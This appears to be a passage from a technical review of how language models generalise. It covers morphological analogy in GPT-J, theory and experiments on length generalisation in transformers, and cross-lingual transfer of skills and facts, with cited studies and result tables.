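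In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) gave a test of this kind to GPT-J, whose training corpus is public. They invented 200 adjectives that do not occur in the corpus and compared the probabilities GPT-J gave to two possible nouns for each, one ending in "-ity" and one in "-ness". They also fitted two simpler models to the nouns in the corpus. One derives general rules, and the other stores all the examples and chooses the ending used by the most similar ones. The table shows how often the better version of each simpler model agreed with GPT-J.

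| Ending | Invented adjective | Rule model | Analogy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| -able | tegornable | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| -ish | friquish | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| -ive | cormasive | 66.2% | 68.8% |
| -ous | momogorous | 65.7% | 70.3% |

The first two endings are so regular that rules and analogy predict the same answers. The other two vary more in English ("sensitivity" but "manipulativeness"). For these, the analogy model matched GPT-J better, although the difference for "-ive" was small and not statistically significant.

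GPT-J's choices also depended on how often individual words occur. For the invented adjective "pepulative", it gave "pepulativeness" a higher probability than "pepulativity". Most similar adjectives form nouns in "-ity", but "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the corpus and "manipulativity" 26 times. Hofmann and colleagues argue that people count each distinct word once, whereas language models are influenced by the number of occurrences. When 22 English speakers judged the same adjectives, GPT-J's choices matched the majority's for 63% of those in "-ive" and 50% of those in "-ous". GPT-4's choices matched for only 44% and 40%.

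Newer studies have also found that models differ from people. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) tested small transformers on invented Spanish verbs that 107 native speakers had already inflected. As its title indicates, the models learned an irregular pattern in real verbs but did not extend it to the invented ones as the speakers did.

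### Abstract rules or stored examples?

Hofmann and colleagues also claim that GPT-J does not use rules even for regular endings. For all ten adjective endings they examined, GPT-J was more confident about nouns that were common in its training data than about rare ones. They argue that frequency should not affect the model's confidence if a rule produces a noun such as "selfishness" afresh each time. The finding is good evidence that the model stores many nouns, but it could store familiar nouns and still apply a rule to new ones.

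Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, found more rule-like behaviour in the choice between "a" and "an". The choice depends on the sound of the next word, but a model trained on text receives no audio. Kim and Lee studied token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside a model, in three models with one to three billion parameters. They trained a simple classifier to separate words that start with a vowel sound from words that start with a consonant sound, using only words whose spelling matches their sound, such as "apple" and "banana". It then classified nearly all the exceptions correctly, including "hour" and "university".

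The classifier had found a single direction in embedding space that carries this information. Kim and Lee created 500 artificial tokens and moved each one along that direction, leaving everything else unchanged. The models switched from favouring "a" to favouring "an". Since the tokens had never occurred in training, the models could not have memorised an article for them.

This is strong evidence that the models use a feature shared by thousands of words. It does not rule out analogy, because a system that compared words almost entirely by their first sound would behave the same way. Kim and Lee say that their experiments cannot show whether the models apply a symbolic rule. The choice of article is also highly regular, which makes it especially hard to tell a rule from analogy.

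*Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) rejects the assumption that generalisation requires algebraic rules that operate on words. It argues that human language consists of flexible combinations of patterns that vary in size and abstractness. If so, a model could be sensitive to particular examples and still have a grammar like a person's, though relying on the wrong kind of frequency could make it different.

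Researchers could test this more directly by training two copies of a model on filtered corpora. A few words like "manipulativeness" would occur more often in one corpus than in the other, and the researchers would adjust the counts of less similar words to keep the overall frequencies of "-ness" and "-ity" after "-ive" the same in both. Both models should form the same noun from "pepulative" if they apply a general rule for "-ive" adjectives, but their preferences should differ if they rely on similar stored words.

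## Can models handle inputs longer than those they were trained on?

Arithmetic is a clearer test of whether a model has learned a rule, because the same procedure adds numbers of any length. A model that has learned this procedure from numbers with up to 15 digits should also be able to add 20-digit numbers. Staying accurate on inputs longer than any in training is called length generalisation.

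Transformers often fail on inputs longer than those they were trained on. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Nogueira and colleagues in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters learned to add 15-digit numbers but could not add 20-digit ones. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), Zhou, Bradley and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on addition and on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. The models did no better than chance on inputs five or more tokens longer than any in training.

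Other tasks gave very different results. Zhou and colleagues trained the same kind of model to count from one number to another. The training sequences had at most 50 numbers, but the model counted almost perfectly through sequences of 100.

### How transformers represent position

A transformer draws on earlier tokens through attention. For each token, it scores every earlier token and averages their contents, weighted by the scores. Scores based on content alone would not reflect the order of the earlier tokens, so developers usually add a position encoding.

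Absolute encodings add a learned vector to each token, with a different vector for each position. If no training input has more than 50 tokens, training never adjusts the vector for position 51, and the model's response to it is unpredictable. Zhou and colleagues avoided this by starting training examples at random points in a longer window, so that training adjusted every vector. Their models still failed at parity and addition, so untrained position vectors cannot be the whole explanation.

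Relative encodings make the score depend on the distance between two tokens instead of their absolute positions. Rotary encodings, a common choice in recent language models, do this by rotation. The model computes a query vector q for the current token at position i and a key vector k for an earlier token at position j, and rotates each by an angle proportional to its position. In two dimensions, the score is

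|q| |k| cos(α + (i − j)θ)

where α is the angle between the two vectors before rotation and θ is the rotation per position. Moving both tokens 100 places along leaves the score unchanged. Real models use many pairs of dimensions, each with its own θ. The problem of unseen positions then becomes one of unseen distances, because a model trained on 4,000 tokens has never compared two tokens 10,000 places apart. The slowest rotations may not complete a full turn within the training length, so longer distances produce unfamiliar angles.

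Randomised position encodings expose the model to large position numbers without long training inputs. A 50-token example might receive 50 increasing numbers drawn at random from 1 to 2,000, instead of 1 to 50. The model then has to rely on the order of the numbers, since their exact values keep changing.

A transformer can also work without position encodings. Each token draws only on the tokens before it, which gives the model some information about order. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) note that such models did surprisingly well in earlier comparisons and may be hard to beat with general-purpose encodings.

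### The RASP-L conjecture

Zhou and colleagues looked for the explanation in the tasks. They started with RASP, a programming language that Weiss and colleagues designed in 2021 to mirror the operations of a transformer. A RASP program can apply the same operation to every position separately, or combine information across positions as attention does. RASP has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

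Zhou and colleagues' version, RASP-L, also restricts arithmetic on positions. A program can compare two positions or step to the next or previous one, but it cannot halve a position to find the middle of the input. Their conjecture is that a transformer will probably generalise to longer inputs if three conditions hold:

- A single transformer could solve the task at every length.
- A short RASP-L program solves the task.
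- The training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works on them but fails on longer inputs.

They compared four tasks for which they could write short programs with three for which they could not.

| Task | Short RASP-L program? | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | Yes | Nearly perfect at twice the training length |
| Find the most frequent symbol | Yes | Perfect with at least 10 extra tokens |
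| Copy a string without repeated symbols | Yes | Perfect at length 50 after training up to 40 |
| Sort numbers | Yes | Strong at length 50 after training up to 35 |
| Copy a string made of two symbols | No | Failure |
| Add two numbers | No | Chance |
| Parity | No | Chance |

Counting shows what a suitable program looks like. Given the numbers 2 and 5, the model has to write 2, 3, 4, 5 and then a stop token. To choose each token, it can follow these steps:

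1. Find the start of the current problem and read the two numbers after it.
2. If the answer is still empty, write the first number.
3. If the latest number written equals the second number, stop.
4. Otherwise, write the latest number plus one.

No step depends on the length of the sequence. The numbers in training ranged from 0 to 155, so longer test sequences contained no new numbers and differed only in length. Models trained on sequences of a single length did not generalise at all.

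The natural way to compute parity is to read the string from left to right and switch between "even" and "odd" at every 1. This takes n sequential steps for a string of n symbols, but a transformer has only a fixed number of layers to process the string before answering. It could instead add up all the 1s at once and check whether the total is even, but this is also difficult because attention produces averages. In a string of 100 symbols, 50 ones give an average of 0.50 and 51 ones give 0.51, and the gap shrinks as the string grows. Longer strings can also have totals larger than any in training.

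The conjecture suggests that a different format could make the task learnable. Zhou and colleagues labelled each symbol with a letter, so that 00110 became "a0 b0 c1 d1 e0", and trained the model to write "+ c − d +" as its working. A plus sign means an even number of 1s so far, and each 1 switches the sign. With this format, the model needs to do only one step of the procedure for each token it writes. Some models trained on strings of up to 30 symbols solved strings of 50 perfectly, as did all models trained on strings of up to 40.

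Similar changes helped with addition. We usually write the leading digit first, but that digit can depend on carries from every column to its right, as in 381 + 619 = 1000. When Zhou and colleagues labelled the digits and reversed their order in the answer, most models trained on more than 40 digits could add 50-digit numbers with the longest possible carries. None of the models given labels but the usual order could do this until the researchers included many more long carries in training.

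Writing out steps can also make a task harder. A scratchpad that would seem natural to a person reduced accuracy at finding the most frequent symbol, because producing it required a more complex program than finding the answer directly.

These changes in format are better evidence for the conjecture than the original seven tasks. Earlier studies had already reported that addition and parity were hard, whereas Zhou and colleagues used the conjecture to work out which changes would help. But the conjecture is informal and does not predict how far a model will generalise. Finding the shortest program for a task is probably intractable, so a task may have a short program that nobody has found.

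### C-RASP and learning in the limit

Huang and colleagues turned the conjecture into a theorem using C-RASP, a related language based on counting. A C-RASP program can count the positions so far that meet a condition, add and subtract such counts, and compare them. In their version, a program can also use position in two limited ways, by looking at nearby tokens or at a repeating pattern such as every third position.

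Yang and colleagues give the example of brackets nested at most four deep, with a for an opening bracket and b for a closing one. If #a is the number of a's so far, a string is valid when

0 ≤ #a − #b ≤ 4 at every position, and #a = #b at the end.

The same two conditions work for a string of any length. Parity has no C-RASP program. C-RASP can compare counts, but Huang and colleagues prove that no combination of its operations can test whether a count is even.

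Their theorem concerns an idealised learner. For each length n, the learner is given the correct output for every possible input of up to n/2 tokens. It then chooses the simplest transformer, or nearly the simplest, that fits all these examples and can process n tokens. If a C-RASP program solves the task, only a finite number of different algorithms are simple enough to be chosen. Each incorrect one makes a mistake at some length and is ruled out once the training inputs are that long. Once n is large enough, only correct algorithms remain and the learner is right on all inputs of up to n tokens, which is called learning in the limit.

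Huang and colleagues also prove that this guarantee does not cover copying arbitrary strings or adding numbers. For the tasks it does cover, the information from the first half of an input that is needed to process the second half fits in a number of bits proportional to log N, where N is the length of each half. That is enough to store a few counts, but copying a random string of N binary symbols requires all N bits.

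The theory predicted experimental results well. Huang and colleagues trained transformers with absolute encodings on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. The models generalised on the 13 of 17 simple formal languages that have C-RASP programs, and failed on the other four. One of the tasks they failed seems trivial for a person, who must decide whether the last symbol other than e is a b in a string of a's, b's and e's. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) uses the same theory to explain why transformers keep making occasional errors on flip-flop tasks, which require remembering the most recently stored value.

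The theorem covers only transformers with absolute position encodings or none. However, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) cite later work showing that C-RASP with positions can also express transformers with rotary encodings, so they expect those transformers to have equivalent limits (*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*). The theorem also assumes that the learner sees every short input and fits them all perfectly, and its measure of simplicity penalises attention between distant positions. Ordinary training has no such penalty, although Huang and colleagues argue that the usual random starting weights have a similar effect.

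### How long do the training inputs need to be?

Huang and colleagues prove that a sufficient training length exists without saying what it is. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, derived the first explicit bounds for transformers, covering models with one or two layers. For one layer with rounded arithmetic, it is enough to train up to a length on the order of

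max(2^(p/γ), L² Δ⁷ |Σ|⁶ τ² / ε²)

Here p is the number of bits of precision and γ is the smallest gap between the highest attention score and any lower one. L measures the size of the weights, Δ is the period of any repeating position pattern, |Σ| is the number of different tokens, τ is how far back the model uses exact distances, and ε is the acceptable error. If the second term dominates, halving the acceptable error quadruples the length.

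The proof shows that a short string can stand in for any long one. If the output depends only on the proportions of different tokens, a string of 10,000 tokens that is 30% a's and 70% b's produces the same output as a string of ten with the same proportions. Two models that give the same outputs on all short strings must therefore give nearly the same outputs on long ones.

The formula is more useful for showing what makes a task harder than for choosing a training length, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, |Σ|⁶ alone is 10³⁰. In experiments with very small models, error levelled off as test inputs got longer, and at a lower value when the training inputs were longer. Tasks with larger weights or longer periods had higher errors, as the theory predicts.

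Yang and colleagues proved that no such formula exists for C-RASP programs in general, even at depth two, which corresponds to two-layer transformers. Their proof uses equations with whole-number solutions.

1. For any polynomial equation, they construct a C-RASP program that accepts a string only if the numbers of its different letters solve the equation.
2. If the equation has no solution, the program rejects every string. To rule this out, a learner needs a training string long enough to encode a solution.
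3. Suppose a formula gave a sufficient training length for every program of a given size. Checking all strings up to that length would then reveal whether any equation had a solution.
4. Mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can do this for all such equations, so the formula cannot exist.

The required length therefore grows faster than any computable function of program size. This is consistent with the two-layer bound of Izzo and colleagues, because their model excludes the abrupt jumps in output that seem necessary to simulate C-RASP's comparisons.

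Yang and colleagues' impossibility result applies to transformers that round numbers everywhere except inside attention, so that attention can still detect one token among arbitrarily many. If the model also rounds to a fixed number of bits inside attention, a bound does exist, and it is exponential in the size of the model. This bound cannot be much improved in the worst case, because a one-layer transformer with p bits of precision can accept only strings containing at least 2^p a's. On shorter strings, it behaves exactly like a model that rejects everything. With p = 20, the shortest string it accepts has about a million tokens.

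Since real computers use fixed precision, the exponential bound is closer to practice. Both results concern the worst case over all programs of a given size, and many tasks are far easier. Yang and colleagues note that a learner restricted to one-layer programs can learn to decide whether a string has more a's than b's from strings no longer than roughly the square of the largest constant those programs may use. The results also assume that the learner sees every string up to the chosen length and fits them all perfectly. Real training uses gradient descent on a small sample, and none of these theorems shows what a model trained that way will learn.

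### A few long strings or many short ones?

Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, studied learners that see only a sample of strings. They asked how to divide a fixed number of training tokens between more strings and longer strings. For transformers with fixed precision and no position encodings, the error on longer inputs is at most proportional to

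1 / (N × a(K)), where a(K) = P(Bin(K, 1/s) ≥ C)

N is the number of training strings, K is their maximum length and s is the number of different symbols. C is the number of informative events a string may need before it reveals the model's long-run behaviour. Each new symbol has at least a 1/s chance of being such an event, so a(K) is a lower bound on the chance that K symbols contain enough of them.

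If there are two symbols and C = 10, then at K = 10 every symbol has to be informative, and a(K) is about 0.001. At K = 20, a(K) is about 0.59, so doubling the length reduces the number of strings needed by a factor of about 600. Doubling the length again, to K = 40, reduces the number of strings needed by less than half, because most strings are already informative at K = 20.

Experiments with ordinary gradient training showed the same pattern. In one task, the model had to detect whether all 15 letters of an alphabet had appeared, which is possible only in strings of at least 15 letters. With the same number of training tokens, longer training strings often gave better accuracy on test strings five times the training length. More complex tasks needed both longer strings and more of them, while the size of the trained model made relatively little difference. The theory's constants are too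 large to be used for choosing an actual training length. The experiments also used strings of random symbols, and it is much less clear how often informative events occur in natural text.

### Chains of thought at new lengths

Writing out intermediate steps lets a model do more work on a longer input, but the steps then form a longer text than any it was trained on. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, proved that gradient descent can overcome this problem for some tasks. Their one-layer model, which has no position encodings, has to track a value through a series of changes and write down each new value.

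When a model tracks a value through a series of changes, how well it handles longer problems depends on the type of change. If the value is a position on a six-point dial and each change is a rotation, only one rotation leads from any given position to any other. After training on short problems, the model generalises to lengths of up to d^c, where d is the length of the longest problem the set-up allows and c is a constant between 0 and 1. If the value is instead the location of a ball under one of five cups and each change rearranges the cups, 24 of the 120 possible rearrangements move the ball from the first cup to the third. This ambiguity makes the model's attention less focused on the relevant step, and the model generalises only to a fixed multiple of the training length.

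Huang, Wen and colleagues also prove that the model can extend its range by training on its own solutions, which doubles the length of problem it can solve each round. Experiments were consistent with both results.

Kraus and colleagues prove a more general limit. With a fixed set of tokens and standard position encodings, the C-RASP guarantee extends to chains of thought only for problems in TC⁰, the class that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve. This class includes multiplication and sorting. A transformer with a chain of thought can in principle carry out any computation, but the weights that do so may not be learnable from short examples.

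They also prove that two changes to the format remove the limit. The first gives every position a unique label, or signpost, so the model can refer back to it. The number of labels has to grow with the input. The second records changes instead of values. If a variable starts at 0 and has changed from 0 to 1 three times and from 1 to 0 twice, it must now be 1. The model can work this out by counting, without finding the latest entry. Kraus and colleagues point out that the proof for the cups also uses a growing set of labels, so it does not conflict with the limit.

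The format matters greatly for parity, the task of deciding whether a string has an even or odd number of 1s. For the string 1101, Kraus and colleagues' model writes "even, odd, even, odd", stopping when it has written one more word than there are 1s. The last word is the answer, and the only difficult step is comparing the two counts. Models with 25 million parameters, trained on lengths of up to 30, generalised robustly to 60 with this format but failed with a more obvious one. For rearrangements of five objects, models with signposts stayed accurate up to 1.7 times the training length, and recording changes improved performance further.

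### Long context windows

A context window is the maximum amount of text that a model can process at once. A large window does not show that a model generalises to new lengths. *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers usually pretrain on shorter texts and then continue training on longer ones, so the longer lengths are in-distribution. Long texts also make different demands from long arithmetic problems. Finding one sentence in a book requires ignoring nearly everything else, whereas solving a parity problem, which may be only 60 tokens long, requires using every symbol.

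Vasylenko and colleagues found that more training can reduce accuracy on texts longer than those seen in training, which they describe as overfitting to length. They trained 400-million-parameter transformers on 2,000-token texts and tested them on texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens with RULER, a set of long-context tasks. With weight decay, a standard technique that pulls weights towards zero, performance peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 training steps and then declined. Without it, performance peaked 55% higher, at 44,000 steps, but then fell to almost half by the end of training.

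Dropout, which randomly sets some of a model's activations to zero during training, reduced the problem when applied after a normalisation step. Developers usually apply it before normalisation, which then rescales the remaining signal, so the next layer receives systematically different values in training and in use. Applying dropout after normalisation keeps the average value the same in both, and a further correction keeps the spread nearly the same.

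The researchers tested this on SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model that had so far trained only on texts of up to 4,000 tokens. They replaced its rotary layers with attention to the most recent 4,000 tokens and continued training at the same length. In the needle test, the model has to find one planted item in a long text.

| Version of SmolLM3 | Needle, 8K tokens | Needle, 256K | RULER, 4K | RULER, 8K | RULER, 32K |
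|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 83.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Modified, with weight decay | 0 | 0 | 83.5 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Dropout in the usual place | 82.2 | 0 | 76.1 | 22.5 | 0.9 |
| Dropout after normalisation | 100 | 100 | 74.1 | 50.6 | 25.5 |
| The same, with corrected spread | 100 | 99.2 | 77.8 | 54.3 | 27.4 |

The two best versions are almost perfect on the needle test at 64 times the training length, but their RULER scores fall by about two-thirds between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens. The needle test therefore greatly overstates how well they use long texts. Dropout also lowered scores by several points at the original length.

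Training on longer texts still works for inputs within the lengths it covers. The finished SmolLM3 base model, which had 100 billion tokens of further training, scored 78.2 at 64,000 tokens on a test of learning from many examples in the prompt, but 4.6 at 128,000. Rescaling its rotary encodings with a method called YaRN raised the score at 128,000 tokens to 83.3, but it fell to 57.4 at 512,000. A version trained on texts of at most 8,000 tokens, with dropout and attention scores adjusted for length, scored 76.2 at 512,000.

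Kraus and colleagues tested three open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on algorithmic tasks, using lengths of 10 to 30. Numbered signposts in the worked examples generally improved accuracy, especially at the longer lengths, where models without them sometimes did worse than random guessing. These models are much weaker than the leading systems of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to how well those systems can calculate in text alone at greater lengths. Systems that can run code don't have to calculate in text. The coding agents that solved problems in esoteric languages by writing Python programs could do the same for addition, and a short Python program adds 20-digit and 2,000-digit numbers equally well.

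## Does what is learned in one language carry over to others?

Translating a question changes nearly every token but usually leaves the correct answer the same. If a model learned something in English, a question about it in Thai is therefore a large shift in its inputs. In cross-lingual transfer, a model applies knowledge or skills it learned in one language to tasks in another.

Multilingual BERT, a version of Google's BERT model pretrained on separate collections of text in 104 languages, transferred surprisingly well between languages in early tests. Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, fine-tuned it on labelled examples in one language and found that it could then do the same task in others, including some with a different script. Wu and Dredze (2019), in *Beto, Bentz, Becas*, tried five tasks across 39 languages and found it competitive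 with the best published methods for languages without labelled examples. Transfer worked best between languages of similar structure, and Pires and colleagues also noted "systematic deficiencies" for certain pairs.

Those tasks, such as labelling parts of speech, test skills, and the text itself contains most of what the model needs. To recall a fact, however, the model must have stored it. According to the survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), Peng Hu and colleagues found that factual recall transfers poorly between languages, while reasoning that needs no stored knowledge transfers almost perfectly. More recent work broadly supports this division, but the size of the difference depends on how researchers measure transfer.

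### Why raw gaps mislead

*Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues, 2026) compares 20 models on three benchmarks. MGSMv2 contains school maths problems in English and ten other languages, and MMLU-ProX-Lite contains academic multiple-choice questions in English and 28 others. ECLeKTic contains questions about facts from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language, written in that language and translated into eleven others. The source language is English for the first two benchmarks and the language of the article for ECLeKTic. The other languages are target languages.

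Accuracy in the target language rose almost linearly with accuracy in the source language (R² above 0.94 on every benchmark). Accuracy on unfamiliar data often has a similar relationship to accuracy on familiar data. A model that improves in English will therefore usually improve in Thai too, even if it has become no better at transfer.

Suppose two models each answer any given question correctly 80% as often in a target language as in the source language. A model's pass rate on a question is the share of repeated attempts it gets right.

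| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Source pass rates on three questions | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 |
| Target pass rates | 0.16, 0.32, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.64, 0.80 |
| Mean target accuracy | 32% | 64% |
| Gap between source and target means | 8 points | 16 points |
| Transfer score | 37% | 67% |

The stronger model has twice the weaker model's target accuracy but also twice its gap, so it transfers better by the first measure and worse by the second. It also has a higher transfer score, which is the share of correct source answers that are also correct in the target language.

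The trouble is that all three measures mix two things. If S is the source pass rate and T the target pass rate, mean target accuracy is

∫ E[T | S = s] p(s) ds

The first factor is the average target pass rate on questions with source pass rate s, and it describes transfer. The second, p(s), is how common such questions are, and it describes how hard the model finds the benchmark in the source language. Bajpai and colleagues replace p(s) with a uniform distribution, so that every level of difficulty counts equally. The result is their Hardness Adjusted Transfer (HAT) score:

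HAT = 2 ∫₀¹ E[T | S = s] ds

With perfect transfer, E[T | S = s] = s and the integral is 1/2, so the factor of 2 makes the score 1. To estimate it, they fit a straight line through the origin, T = mS, and the score is then simply the slope:

m = Σ sᵢtᵢ / Σ sᵢ²

For the weaker model above, this gives 0.448 / 0.56 = 0.8, and for the stronger one 1.6 / 2.0 = 0.8.

Real models show both kinds of distortion. On ECLeKTic, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had a higher target accuracy than GPT-OSS 20B (25.4% compared with 18.0%), but their HAT scores were nearly the same (82.2 and 80.1 out of 100). On MMLU-ProX-Lite, Google's Gemma 3 27B had a higher HAT score than the much smaller Gemma 3 1B (77.2 compared with 58.4), even though its gap between English and other languages was larger (6.4 points compared with 2.7), which on its own would suggest worse transfer.

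Guessing can also affect the HAT score. Dividing average target accuracy by average source accuracy would give both Gemma models about 85%. HAT separates them because it compares answers question by question, and a weak model may guess correctly on one question in English and on a different one in Thai. Some of Gemma's improvement may therefore reflect less guessing.

Bajpai and colleagues also split the models by whether their training data ended before January 2025. The median HAT score rose from 91 in the older group to 98 in the newer group on the maths problems, from 73 to 88 on the academic questions and from 65 to 75 on the single-language facts. In their main analysis, which grouped some newer models with the older ones, scores on the facts showed no progress. They warn that contamination could explain some of the near-perfect scores.

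### Skills trained in one language

Experiments that control the training language give more direct evidence. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train nine models with up to eight billion parameters on puzzles with checkable answers, using one of eleven languages at a time. The table shows the average gain in percentage points on new puzzles of the same kinds for models rewarded for reasoning in English.

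| Language of the training puzzles | Tested in English | Tested in French | Tested in Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 25.9 | 21.8 | 17.3 |
| Spanish | 24.0 | 24.6 | 18.6 |
| French | 23.0 | 25.6 | 19.0 |
| Swahili | 20.4 | 19.3 | 32.2 |

Most of the gain carried over, even to Italian, Korean and Portuguese, which none of the training runs included. Swahili benefited much more from its own training data than from any other language. Some of the shared gain may come from learning how to present an answer. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) suggests that apparent transfer may in many cases reflect a better fit to the test's format. Certain combinations of model and training language also caused large losses in other languages, which the averages don't show.

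Dobler and colleagues also compared rewarding models for reasoning in English with rewarding them for reasoning in the language of the prompt. In the languages used for training, English reasoning scored only 1.3 to 4.1 points higher on average, depending on the model. Earlier studies with little or no such training had reported losses of ten points or more from reasoning in languages other than English.

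In *Skill Issue* (2026), Cheng, Gaber and colleagues had two copies of the same model play games against each other, with each copy receiving the game in a different language. If a skill were equally available in both languages, neither copy should win more often. All three models tested, each with about four billion parameters, played best in English on average, and Hebrew was consistently among their weakest languages.

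When Gemma 4 played noughts and crosses in German, it lost more often than it won, by a margin of 22% of games. When the instructions stayed in German but the model reasoned in English, it won more often than it lost, by 20% of games, which closed 89% of the gap to playing entirely in English. The model evidently had the skill but used it badly when reasoning in German. Switching the language of reasoning helped much less in a simple form of poker, so reasoning cannot be the only stage at which language matters.

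Reading comprehension is also worse in languages other than English. da Silva and Eicher (2026), in *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, gave five models the same articles in English and 16 target languages, and always asked for the answer in English. On the more demanding questions, the average score was about 17% lower when the article was not in English, and the drop was larger for languages with few digital resources. This may exaggerate the loss of comprehension, because the score counts words shared with an English reference answer, and a model can reuse the wording of an English article but has to translate the others. When people compared the answers, which partly avoids this problem, they preferred those based on articles in better-resourced languages in 61.6% of decisive judgements.

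### Invented facts in two languages

To test whether facts transfer between languages, researchers need to know which languages each fact appeared in during training. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) therefore invented 2,048 facts, such as "Cultramive is a company that sells silver-plated bicycles". They pretrained models from scratch on equal amounts of text in two languages and mixed in documents that paraphrased the facts. Each fact appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language, and the facts covered all sixteen combinations. They then tested the models with multiple-choice questions in both languages.

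For languages A and B, they fitted the equation

acc_A = α + β_A N_A + β_B N_B + ε

Here acc_A is accuracy on questions in language A, and N_A and N_B are the numbers of times the fact appeared in each language. β_A is the accuracy gained from each appearance in A, β_B is the accuracy gained from each appearance in B, and ε is the error. The cross-lingual equivalence score is

CL_eq(B→A) = 100 × β_B / β_A

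If 100 English documents about a fact raise accuracy in English by 5 points, and 100 Arabic documents raise accuracy in English by 1 point, the score from Arabic to English is 20%. Gaber and colleagues average this with the score from English to Arabic. Because the score is a ratio, a model that learns all facts more easily does not automatically score higher.

For a model with 360 million parameters, trained on English and Arabic, a document in the other language was worth only 0.9% as much as one in the language of the question. The figure for English and Russian was 1.9%. With seven billion parameters, the figure for English and Arabic was still only 5.9%. Two common remedies made little difference at the smaller size. Swapping some words for their translations during training gave 2.2%, and rewarding similar activations for parallel passages gave 2.5%.

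English and Arabic differ in grammar, script and vocabulary, so any of these could be the obstacle to transfer. Gaber and colleagues removed every difference except the tokens by training a model on two copies of English that had identical grammar and meaning but no tokens in common. They added 65,536, the size of the vocabulary, to every token's index in the second copy. If "cat" was token 500 in the first copy, it was token 66,036 in the second.

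The score was −2.6%, which is zero within measurement noise, and −1.5% for a model with seven billion parameters. Using the same documents for both copies did not help. The model learned embeddings with a similar overall structure for each copy, but it did not match each token with its counterpart in the other copy.

Gaber and colleagues then made each token share a fixed part of its embedding with its twin. The score was 8.6% with 20% of the embedding tied and 82.7% with 50% tied, and it approached 100% as the tied share neared the whole embedding. When twins started with identical embeddings that training could change, the score was 78.6%, so ordinary training partly undid the initial match.

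This suggested a remedy for real languages, which the paper calls word-wise translation. A reversible dictionary replaces each Arabic word with an English one but keeps the Arabic word order and grammar, as in "failed the languages the disjoint in sharing the knowledge". The model trains on this text, and software converts its output back into Arabic script.

| Languages and model size | Ordinary text | Word-wise translation |
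|---|---|---|
| English and Arabic, 360 million | 0.9% | 12.6% |
| English and Arabic, 7 billion | 5.9% | 12.5% |
| English and Russian, 360 million | 1.9% | 23.3% |

Sharing tokens helps only if the tokens have the same meaning. When Gaber and colleagues shuffled the dictionary, the score for English and Arabic fell to 3.0%. When they only spelled Arabic words in Latin letters, the score was −0.3%. One drawback of the method is that the converted Arabic takes about 30% more tokens.

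The experiment with two copies of English is strong evidence that separate tokens are enough to stop facts from carrying over. Separate tokens don't fully explain the barrier for Arabic, because most of it remained after word-by-word translation. Facts may also carry over more easily between English and Spanish than this result suggests, because those languages share an alphabet and many words. In the equation, every appearance of a fact adds the same amount, but in practice later appearances add less.

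### Removing facts from a Persian corpus

In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) took a 572-million-parameter model trained on English and continued its pretraining on Persian text. They had chosen 500 real facts to test, and had deleted from the Persian text every sentence that mentioned a fact's subject, such as Albert Einstein. The model then had to choose the right completion of a Persian sentence from five plausible options.

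The table separates the facts that each model got right in English from those it got wrong. If knowledge transfers, the model should be right more often in Persian on the first group than on the second.

| Persian training data | Persian accuracy, facts right in English | Persian accuracy, facts wrong in English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | 24.1% |
| Every sentence with the subject removed | 39.9% | 24.4% |
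| Sentences with both subject and answer removed | 48.9% | 30.1% |
| Complete corpus | 59.7% | 32.1% |

The second row gives the best estimate of transfer. Some facts being easier can't explain all of the 15.5-point difference between the groups, because the difference was only 3.4 points for the model that had seen no Persian. But the model could not recall in Persian most of the facts it knew in English. Deleting a similar amount of unrelated text had almost no effect on accuracy, so the loss came from the missing facts.

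The third row shows the risk of using weaker controls. Removing only the sentences that state a fact left enough evidence in the surrounding text for the model to learn some of it directly. Wrong answers that are easy to rule out can also make results misleading. The 39.9% figure rose to 49.9% with randomly chosen wrong answers, because a Persian name, for example, makes an Iranian city a good guess.

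Transfer depended heavily on how often a subject appeared in the English corpus. Facts about subjects that appeared fewer than 1,000 times hardly transferred, while accuracy reached 46–51% for subjects that appeared between 100,000 and ten million times. This limits the transfer of local knowledge, because the median Persian-related subject appeared only 284 times in the English text. On Persian-related facts, the model did no better than the one without Persian training.

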